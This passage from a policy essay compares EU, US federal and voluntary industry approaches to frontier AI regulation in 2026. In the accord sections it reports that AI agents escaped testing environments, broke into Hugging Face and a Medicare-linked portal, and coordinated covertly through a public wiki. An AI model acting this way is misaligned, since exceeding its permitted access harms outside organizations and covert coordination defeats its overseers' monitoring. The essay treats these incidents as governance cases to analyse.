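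Under Article 55, a developer must evaluate its model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Suppose Tarn AI, the invented company from earlier, wants to sell its model in Europe after the model helped 40% of novices through its pathogen test. California would let Tarn release the model under a lenient threshold that Tarn set itself, but in Europe Tarn would have a legal duty to reduce the risk, regardless of its own policy. Tarn and the regulator might still argue about how much reduction was enough, since Article 55 doesn't specify an amount.

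A developer also cannot avoid these duties by keeping quiet about a powerful model. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a panel of outside scientists can send an alert to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, if a simple majority of its members agree. The Commission can then investigate and may designate the model as having systemic risk.

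### How the code fits into the act

Article 55 leaves open practical questions, such as which risks a developer should test for and how to secure a model. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a voluntary tool for resolving them. Independent experts prepared the code in consultation with interested groups, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters explain how to comply with Article 53. Its safety and security chapter, which is relevant only to the most advanced models, explains how to comply with Article 55.

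The Commission and the AI Board have accepted the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. For companies that sign, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the code and promises less administrative work and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories also expected less scrutiny and smaller fines.

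Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines must still comply with the act and find another way to prove its compliance. The same applies to any chapter a company opts out of. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that opting out of a chapter means losing the easier route to compliance on that subject.

About 26 companies had signed the code by August 1, 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's list now shows 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying the copyright rules went too far and other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act.

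If Kaplan is right, Meta may be able to comply more cheaply in its own way, but it gives up the assurance that the Commission will accept its method.

The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal is evidence against that, although the pressure to sign is real because a company that refuses must do more to show that it complies. That pressure may be growing. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers in their dealings with the Commission's AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects developers either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. On this reading, the office uses the code to assess even companies that rejected it, which gives Kaplan's complaint more weight.

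### What the Commission can do

The act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since August 2, 2026 it has had four main powers, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out:

- **Information:** It can demand documents and answers from a developer.
- **Evaluation:** It can test a model, or have somebody else test it, and demand the necessary access.
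- **Orders:** It can require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU.
- **Fines:** It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer with €20 billion in annual revenue could owe €600 million, while the highest penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a company for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers, or for refusing access to a model. METR, by contrast, could only tell its readers that Anthropic had removed much of the evidence from its report.

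Before the Commission issues an order, it normally holds a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can then declare binding. Tarn might offer to keep its model off the European market until its filters block help with pathogens. Once the Commission had made that promise binding, Tarn would have to keep it even if a rival launched a competing product, whereas Anthropic's promise to pause was never binding in this way.

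Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a further regulation that took effect on August 10, 2026. The regulation covers how developers give access to their models, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings. The Commission can therefore appoint an outside evaluator that the developer did not choose, which even the Illinois audit law does not allow.

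The power to order a recall is a form of shutdown authority, and it applies to any general-purpose model that breaks the rules or poses a serious enough risk. But it covers only the EU, so it would do little about a model that escaped from an American laboratory before its developer offered it in Europe.

Staffing is another limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). METR's review of a single question at Anthropic occupied the equivalent of two and a half people for 11 weeks. At that rate, the unit could run about 14 such reviews at once if its staff did nothing else, but it deals with more than 30 developers.

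### Replacing duties and filling them in

Australia's guidance and the EU's code are both voluntary documents meant to encourage good practice, but only the EU's code explains how to meet a legal duty specific to frontier models. Developers would still have to assess and reduce systemic risks if the EU withdrew its code, though they would lose a convenient set of instructions. Australia's guidance was not tied to any such duty, so withdrawing it in early 2026 would not have changed what the law required of frontier developers.

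| | Australia's 2025 plan | Australia's 2026 proposal | EU act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Existing laws; companies may choose to follow the guidance | A future statute | The act sets the duties, and the code describes one way to meet them |
| Who checks | Existing regulators, advised by the AI Safety Institute | A new regulator, with independent evaluation of models | The Commission, which can appoint independent experts |
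| What follows a breach | Penalties under existing laws | Significant penalties, with amounts still undecided | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
| Who can order a stop | Nobody has a general power over frontier models | No such power reported so far | The Commission, within the EU |

The European arrangement keeps some of the flexibility that supporters of soft law value. Experts can revise a code as testing methods improve without lawmakers having to amend the act, and companies can propose a better method than the code's. Companies also have a strong reason to take part. The code offers a careful developer more than the Texas safe harbor does, because Article 55 already applies to the companies that sign.

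Australia's Online Safety Act of 2021 already took a similar approach by providing for enforceable industry codes, and the 2025 plan cites those codes as one way to deal with harm from AI. The government could have combined a short statute for frontier models with a detailed code, and it may still do so.

### The first enforcement

On August 24, 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 developers received them, according to Cornelißen. Some concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency. At first the office sent them mainly to companies that were not already talking with it informally.

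More incidents became public over the next few weeks. On September 5, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission said on September 7 that the company had filed an incident report. On September 11, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By then, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

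OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents, in which models from both companies had broken into outside organizations. The office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Under a purely voluntary arrangement, the companies could have refused to provide more, but the formal requests meant they risked a fine if they did not answer properly.

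In early December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or in January. The Commission had not yet opened a formal investigation over these incidents, so its power to fine is still largely untested.

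The companies may have a good defense, because the act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the act reaches that far. If those experts are right, the European act has a gap like the one in California's law, under which the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold. Both laws would then be weakest during internal testing, when a developer first learns what a new model can do.

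Developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but Regnier would not say when OpenAI's report about the Graz wiki had arrived. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the matter for weeks before the company confirmed it. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped draft the act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. OpenAI did notify the EU of that attack under the act, according to an article linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, so Benifei's complaint may be about timing.

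### The European case against the act

Many European companies think the act costs too much and came before anyone was ready to apply it. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to postpone the act's main obligations for two years. They argued that unclear, overlapping rules were making it harder for Europe to compete. Mistral still signed the code, so a company can find the code useful while objecting to the law's timing.

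The EU later accepted part of this argument. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used to make important decisions about people, until December 2027. For AI built into products that other laws already regulate, it postponed them until August 2028. The 27 national governments were supposed to name central contact points for market supervision by August 2025, but only eight had told the Commission of one by March 2026. A company could reasonably object to paying to comply with rules that its own government was not ready to enforce.

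The high-risk rules cover many ordinary businesses, including companies that only buy or adapt AI. The Article 55 duties fall on a few developers that can afford to train the most advanced models, so the cost argument against those duties is much weaker. The EU made the same distinction when it postponed the high-risk rules but let enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models begin on time.

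Restricting a model can still disrupt other companies. Cornelißen advises managers whose products depend on a particular model to treat its availability in the EU as a separate business risk and to prepare a fallback. A hospital might have to replace software it had used safely because the Commission had restricted the underlying model. Any power to stop a model can cause such disruption, and an agency using it would have to weigh that disruption against the danger.

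Delay can also make people less safe. The act became law in 2024, but the Commission could not fine a developer of a general-purpose model until August 2026, after the breaches at Medicare and Hugging Face. Australia announced mandatory standards about two months after ordering its review, though it still has to pass a law. Companies asked for the EU's long transition to give them time to prepare, and during that time their models became capable of breaking into other organizations' computers.

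## Federal voluntary model review and the push to preempt state law

The European Commission can restrict a dangerous model under a published law. The US Congress has passed no comparable law, so the federal government relies on a voluntary review that President Trump created in June 2026. Within weeks, officials also forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to limit a release. The administration and some members of Congress also want to override state laws on AI development. If they succeeded without creating federal duties, a voluntary program would replace binding state rules.

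### What Executive Order 14409 asks

Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for working with developers. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

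A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The public release may not immediately follow those 30 days.

Suppose Tarn AI, the invented company from earlier, has a model very good at finding flaws in banking software. Tarn could give the government access on June 1 and several banks access on July 1, so the banks could repair their systems before criminals got the same tool. But the order does not require Tarn to take part, to fix a problem that officials find, or to wait any particular time between the banks' access and the public release. The order also does not specify which agency would examine the model during those 30 days.

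The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the review.

The order's binding instructions apply to the government. For example, the Department of Homeland Security must issue directives that speed up the cyber defense of civilian agencies. The order expressly rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developers. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. A rejected draft from May would have allowed 90 days of government access, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026).

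Trump probably could not have made the review mandatory on his own. An article in Just Security argues that a licensing requirement would have needed a new statute or some existing legal authority, which the order did not invoke.

### A first step or a gesture

Liu reports that some people in the industry called the order a sensible first attempt that left companies free to innovate, while others called it a toothless gesture. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) partly agrees with both views, arguing that the order provides the framework for a workable system but fails to make it mandatory.

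The order is better suited to helping banks and hospitals repair their software through early access than to holding back a dangerous model. A developer has little reason to oppose early access if the delay is short, but because the review is voluntary, the developer with the most to lose from a delay can decline to take part. The law firm Taft suggests in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that participation may become an industry norm, although competition could weaken that norm as it weakened Anthropic's pledge to pause.

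### The June 12 export controls

On Friday, June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in a step separate from the order. Anthropic had widely released Fable 5 that week as a limited version of Mythos 5, which it had offered to only a few users because of cybersecurity fears, according to AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's noncitizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

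Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had sent the order in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Department feared military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways to get around the models' safeguards. The company called these weaknesses minor and said other developers' models had them too.

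The government did not publish the order or explain its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies a 2018 export control law as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a license for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about computer chips going to particular buyers in China, but had never applied one so broadly.

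The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic said in a notice quoted by Willison (2026) that it would begin restoring access the next day.

The episode shows that federal officials can stop a model quickly, which no official can do under the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. But export controls are a poor substitute for a general shutdown power. They shut the model down here because Anthropic cut off American users as well as foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to exclude only foreigners, the model would have stayed available to Americans, even if it was dangerous in their hands.

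### A limited release for GPT-5.6

On June 26, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but, at the government's request, released them only to a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, OpenAI did not think such a process should become the long-term default but considered cooperation the best way to reach a wider release. RANE also warned that such restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

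The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI therefore waited 12 days for permission that no statute required.

### Whether this is licensing

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the government now controls the standards for new frontier models, early access to them and the timing of their release. OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, so the request carried an implied threat. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the system involuntary licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors limited government, told Fortune (2026) that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far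 more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor's policy. Agreement among groups with such different politics is unusual.

The evidence comes from only two companies in one month, and nobody knows what officials would have done if OpenAI had refused. But the government did not need to threaten OpenAI openly. The nuclear industry's voluntary inspections worked partly because a regulator could close a plant, and the Commerce Department's power over exports may similarly make AI companies cooperate.

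A nuclear operator, however, can read the rules it has to meet, unlike an AI developer. If Congress created a license for frontier models, Tarn could learn the standard before it started training, submit its test results, receive a decision with reasons, and ask a court to review a refusal. Under the current arrangement, Tarn might not learn of an objection until Commerce sent it a letter, as happened to Anthropic days after launch. Tarn could still sue, but it would not know the government's full case, and it might not want to antagonize officials who would soon review its next model. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system".

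In early August, officials met companies to discuss the completed framework but planned not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wrote that only participating companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, would know the details. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the public still did not know which models the framework covered.

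Some secrecy is sensible, because if the government published its cyber tests, developers could train their models to score just below the threshold, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worried officials most. But Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the tests and the threshold, not the framework. The administration could publish its procedures, deadlines and rules for choosing trusted partners without revealing any test questions.

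Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president delaying one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Some people already suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic, which had been fighting the Defense Department over the military use of its models. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the restrictions on GPT-5.6 as a sign that the policy applied to the whole industry. Those restrictions weaken the suspicion, but OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its own, and the government has not explained the difference.

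Some critics of the process still want the government to keep this power. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic also said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

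### How federal policy could displace state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Executive Order 14409 does not preempt any state law, and a developer can take part in the federal review while obeying California's SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the position of EPIC, which has opposed every federal preemption effort since December 2025.

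A president can still put pressure on states. In December 2025, Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened some states' federal funding, a threat that North Carolina's AI council took into account. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Justice Department later joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Such lawsuits are slow and may fail, because the government has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, and a voluntary federal program leaves little for a state law to conflict with.

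In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and said states should not regulate AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update. Under the proposal, states would keep their general laws on fraud, child protection and consumer protection, their control over where companies build data centers, and their rules for the government's own use of AI. This would leave most of North Carolina's roadmap in place but would probably override California's SB 53.

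### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. The bill would bar state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, says the ban would cover rules on training, evaluating and releasing frontier models.

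In exchange, the House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would create binding federal duties. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework, much as they do in California. They would also have 15 days to report the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. State law currently leaves out many such incidents.

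The draft's audits would go well beyond those in Illinois. Twice a year, an independent organization licensed by the Commerce Department's AI center would check whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, as well as whether it had followed its own framework. A federal auditor could therefore object that Tarn's lax threshold for its pathogen test was reckless, which an Illinois auditor would not have to do. The federal auditor would also have a reason not to be lenient, because the center would have to revoke the auditor's license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected.

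The draft's test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This leaves a lot of room for argument, because no auditor can reliably measure the benefits or the risks. Tarn, for example, might claim that the drugs its model would help discover justified a small chance of an epidemic.

Developers that broke these rules could owe up to $1 million a day for each continuing violation, so hiding the theft of a model for a month could cost about $30 million. The audit penalties do not cover ignoring an auditor's advice, although later regulations could require a company to correct problems.

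| | Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 export controls | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Federal agencies, using classified tests | The Commerce Department, in an unpublished letter | Developers write frameworks; licensed auditors judge whether they are adequate |
| Who checks | The government, if a developer gives it access | The Commerce Department | Auditors licensed by the Commerce Department's AI center |
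| What follows a breach | No penalty in the order | Enforcement under export law | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Who can order a stop | Nobody under the order | The Commerce Department can bar access by foreign nationals | A court can order compliance; the audit rules include no direct shutdown power |

Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it in that form. LawAI wanted narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

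Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. According to Capitol Releases, they had narrowed its preemption of state law after seven weeks of feedback. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which would limit developers' freedom to choose lax thresholds. Most of its duties would apply to companies with over $50 million in revenue that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The bill would cover a laboratory that had spent $3 billion and earned only $100 million, but the state laws' main duties would not apply to it.

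Under the revised bill, outsiders would have to assess the adequacy of safeguards only at companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Other companies above the lower threshold would need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their frameworks. The department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so the bill might not cover dangerous models as training became more efficient. Congress has passed neither proposal.

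### One national rule

Supporters of preemption want companies to follow one set of rules instead of different rules in each state. According to a sponsors' summary cited in The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, that summer's bill would create uniform standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments. Having to follow several state laws currently places only a modest burden on frontier developers because the laws are so similar. The argument for preemption would be much stronger if, for example, one state required a developer to publish security details that another required it to keep secret.

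National security, which OpenAI also raised against SB 1047, is a better reason for a federal role. The NSA can test a model against classified knowledge of real attacks, and federal officials are better placed than California's to judge whether a foreign intelligence service could exploit it. But SB 53 does not require California to make these assessments, and companies could keep complying with it while the NSA tested their models. Federal expertise is a stronger argument for adding a federal review than for removing state duties.

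OpenAI has proposed what it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the recent state laws into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). If Congress copied every protection, including the Illinois audit, none would be lost at first. But states could no longer fix problems on their own, so the narrow definition of an incident that left out the Hugging Face attack would stay in force until Congress changed it.

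The June draft could also have left a year in which no state or federal law required developers to publish a framework. If Congress had enacted it on January 1, 2027, and the bar on state laws had started at once, developers would not have had to publish federal frameworks or hire auditors until January 2028, and both the federal framework rules and the bar would have expired in January 2030. Congress could avoid the initial gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

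The White House may be less willing to accept the duties than preemption. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements for companies. If Congress preempted state law without imposing the duties, the safeguards left specifically for frontier models would mostly be the voluntary review and company promises, including a new set made at the White House in September. Ordinary negligence law might survive, and the Commerce Department could still use export controls, but neither requires a developer to assess a model's dangers before releasing it.

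The June draft offers a compromise on enforcement. A state attorney general could choose to receive companies' incident and audit reports and could sue companies that broke the federal rules, although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put the state's case on hold. For three years, California could not set stricter rules, but it could help enforce the national ones.

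## The White House accord of September 2026

If Congress overrode state law without creating federal duties, the public would depend even more on companies' promises. Six companies made the newest set of promises on September 29, 2026, when they signed a safety accord at the White House. That summer, AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, had gotten out of their developers' tests and into other organizations' systems.

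### The incidents and the companies' response

In June, an OpenAI model gained unauthorized access to a portal linked to Australia's Medicare system. In July, two OpenAI models left a secure testing environment and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models also broke into outside organizations during testing. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board.

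Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that by early August, OpenAI had described how agents coordinated during the Hugging Face attack, and news of more hacks by agents was appearing. Coordination makes agents harder to monitor because each agent's actions may look harmless when reviewed separately. In a joint statement on the New York State Assembly website, the sponsors of the state frontier laws called the summer's events a "warning shot".

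The companies imposed some limits on themselves. OpenAI paused training and shelved a model, and both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning. Because a shelved model earns no revenue, OpenAI gave up more than Anthropic did in 2025, when Anthropic had its safeguards ready in time to launch Claude Opus 4. OpenAI did this without a law like SB 1047, whose release ban was meant to force this kind of restraint.

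But OpenAI acted after its models had broken into other people's systems, when it could expect hard questions from customers and governments. It alone made the decision and can reverse it. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have shelved the model if the incidents had stayed private and a rival had been about to release a better one.

### What the six companies signed

The accord is titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Its signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump signed it as well. Duball does not list Amazon or Microsoft, which were among the first to sign the 2023 commitments, and xAI had not joined the 2023 group. On the day he signed the accord, Trump also signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with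 "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), which is why some headlines call the agreement a "super intelligence" accord.

The accord has four layers:

- **Internal controls:** The company monitors what its frontier models can do and how they behave.
- **Internal review:** The company's own reviewers check whether those controls work.
- **External audit:** An independent auditor or evaluator examines them from outside.
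- **Board oversight:** A committee of the company's board of directors supervises the whole arrangement.

Suppose Tarn AI, the invented company from earlier, has signed the accord. Its engineers set up software that raises an alarm when a coding agent tries to leave its test environment. Tarn's internal reviewers discover that nobody reads the alarms at weekends. The outside auditor confirms this and also finds that the software never raises an alarm for one kind of agent. The board committee reads both findings and can order the chief executive to fix the system before the next launch.

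At each step, the bad news goes to someone with more independence or more power. This improves on the 2023 commitments, which did not provide for an auditor or mention the board. Reporting to the board makes sense because directors can dismiss a chief executive, which no AI regulator in the United States can do. But if Tarn's directors decide that the launch matters more than the weekend alarms, the accord gives nobody else the power to overrule them.

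The wording is also weak. The companies "should implement" the layers, which describes good practice but doesn't quite commit them to it, and the difference could matter in court. If Tarn announced that an independent auditor had reviewed its controls when none had, a consumer protection agency could accuse it of deceiving the public. But if Tarn had only agreed that companies should hire auditors, and then hired none, its lawyers could argue that it never claimed to have one.

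The accord sets no penalties and names no enforcer, and companies do not have to publish the audit results. It says that writing the steps into law may make sense later, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* noted that it left room for federal legislation. The Biden administration went further with the 2023 White House commitments, calling them a first step and saying that new laws would be necessary.

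| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord | Illinois law, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The companies and the White House | Company leaders, who drafted the principles | The legislature lists the topics; each developer writes its own framework |
| Who checks | No designated body | Internal reviewers, an outside auditor and a board committee | An independent auditor with a legal right to the records |
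| What the public sees | Whatever each company publishes | No duty to publish audit results | A summary and a redacted copy of the audit report |
| What follows a breach | Bad publicity | Bad publicity, or action by the company's own board | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can order a stop | The company | The company | No new government power |

The layers resemble the way large companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board. Such checks can fail, as they did at the energy company Enron, which had an outside auditor and a board audit committee when it collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made executives certify their companies' accounts under threat of criminal penalties and created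 a body to inspect the auditors. The accord uses the structure that existed before the scandal but leaves out most of what Congress added.

### The case for self-regulation

House Speaker Mike Johnson, who announced the accord with Trump, called it a statement of principles and standards with commitments "that are voluntary on behalf of the industry" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Johnson's role matters because the Speaker largely controls which bills reach a House vote, and so has much influence over whether the accord's commitments ever become law.

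The accord drew some support from outside the government. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes it as a path toward a standard for self-regulation. Londono considers the accord in many ways a positive step but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Speed is a good argument for the accord. A company can appoint a board committee within weeks, whereas Illinois's required audits do not begin until 2028 and Congress has passed no frontier AI law. The companies also know their own systems, and the summer's incidents began inside their testing environments, which state law barely covers. California's reporting threshold did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, but a company's internal controls could cover such an attack as soon as they are in place.

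Before the accord, City Journal, the conservative Manhattan Institute's magazine, argued that self-regulation offered "the best prospect for sensible measures". It compared AI to the railroads and quoted an 1881 article in *The Atlantic*, whose writer complained that capital and industry had outgrown the government. It also cited an Ipsos poll in which most Democrats and most Republicans did not know which party had the better plan for AI. If voters have no settled view, lawmakers may rush into a bad law.

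However, the railroads are an awkward example for City Journal's purpose. Six years after that article, Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act, which created the first federal regulatory commission to supervise the railroads rather than leaving them to regulate themselves. Historians still disagree about how well the commission worked.

### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026) quotes him as saying that "it really is a form of protection". However, no court can enforce the accord, whereas a constitution allows courts to strike down government actions.

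A moral obligation can still affect behavior. Six chief executives signed in public beside the president, and journalists, employees and rivals could easily criticize a company that ignored the accord. But Anthropic was under the same kind of obligation when it promised to pause development, and it dropped the promise in February. The signatories of the 2023 commitments had also made their promises to a president, and researchers could find public evidence for only about half of what they had promised.

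Trump also argued that "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake", and said the companies were "really going to be policing each other". This argument has some merit, because a bad enough accident might turn customers and lawmakers against every developer, which gives each company a reason to worry about the most careless one. The owners of nuclear plants reasoned the same way after Three Mile Island.

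Nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, but none of the accord's four layers gives competitors a role. The layers run from Tarn's engineers to its directors, and the only outsider is an auditor whose findings Tarn may keep private. A rival can buy access to Tarn's released model and test it, but can't see whether Tarn's agents misbehaved in training.

Keeping audits private is a lost opportunity even for the companies. Under the race model described earlier, an audit that both companies could read might sometimes be enough to keep both careful. If Tarn keeps its audit private, its rival has only Tarn's word to rely on. Publication need not reveal trade secrets, since an auditor could report whether a company's controls passed or failed and keep the details confidential, much as METR stated its conclusions about Anthropic while Anthropic withheld much of the evidence.

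### What the critics object to

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The summary is unkind but fits the four layers fairly well, since three of them are inside the company and experts noted that the companies choose their auditors.

Illinois's binding law shares this weakness, because developers there also choose their auditors, but it gives those auditors a legal right to the records. Under the accord, if Tarn's auditor asked for an embarrassing log file, Tarn could refuse or hire someone else, and no one would have to tell any official.

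A company's choice of auditor matters less when someone else has written the standard, because even a friendly auditor then has to explain a failure. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) argued in June that AI providers were increasingly setting the standards by which others measure their systems. The accord continues that trend. Scribner and colleagues report that, according to Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, the company leaders drafted the list of principles themselves. A company that sets itself modest internal controls can expect to pass an audit of them.

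Shortly before the signing, the Brookings Institution published a broader objection, Tom Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, which focuses on how to get AI laboratories to make decisions in the public interest. Wheeler formerly chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies. His objection applies mostly to the accord's board committee. Directors owe their duties chiefly to the company and its shareholders, so a conscientious director might approve a release that is worth billions to Tarn but endangers strangers. Some AI companies have written a public purpose into their corporate charters, which may help, but the accord does not ask the others to do so.

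*Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, July 2026) argues that many Americans do not trust AI and that only swift legislation can restore their trust. It also criticizes leaders for moving between industry-led self-regulation and strict approval before release. The administration's conduct fits this criticism. In June it barred foreigners from Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit a release, and by the end of September it was celebrating an accord that no one had the job of enforcing. A company planning its next model would struggle to tell which approach was federal policy.

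Liu objects less to soft law than to leaving it in place forever, warning that the country could end up with "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability". The accord arrived more than three years after the first White House commitments. Its line about codification does not guard against indefinite delay, because it sets no date or test for when to codify.

### How the accord could acquire some force

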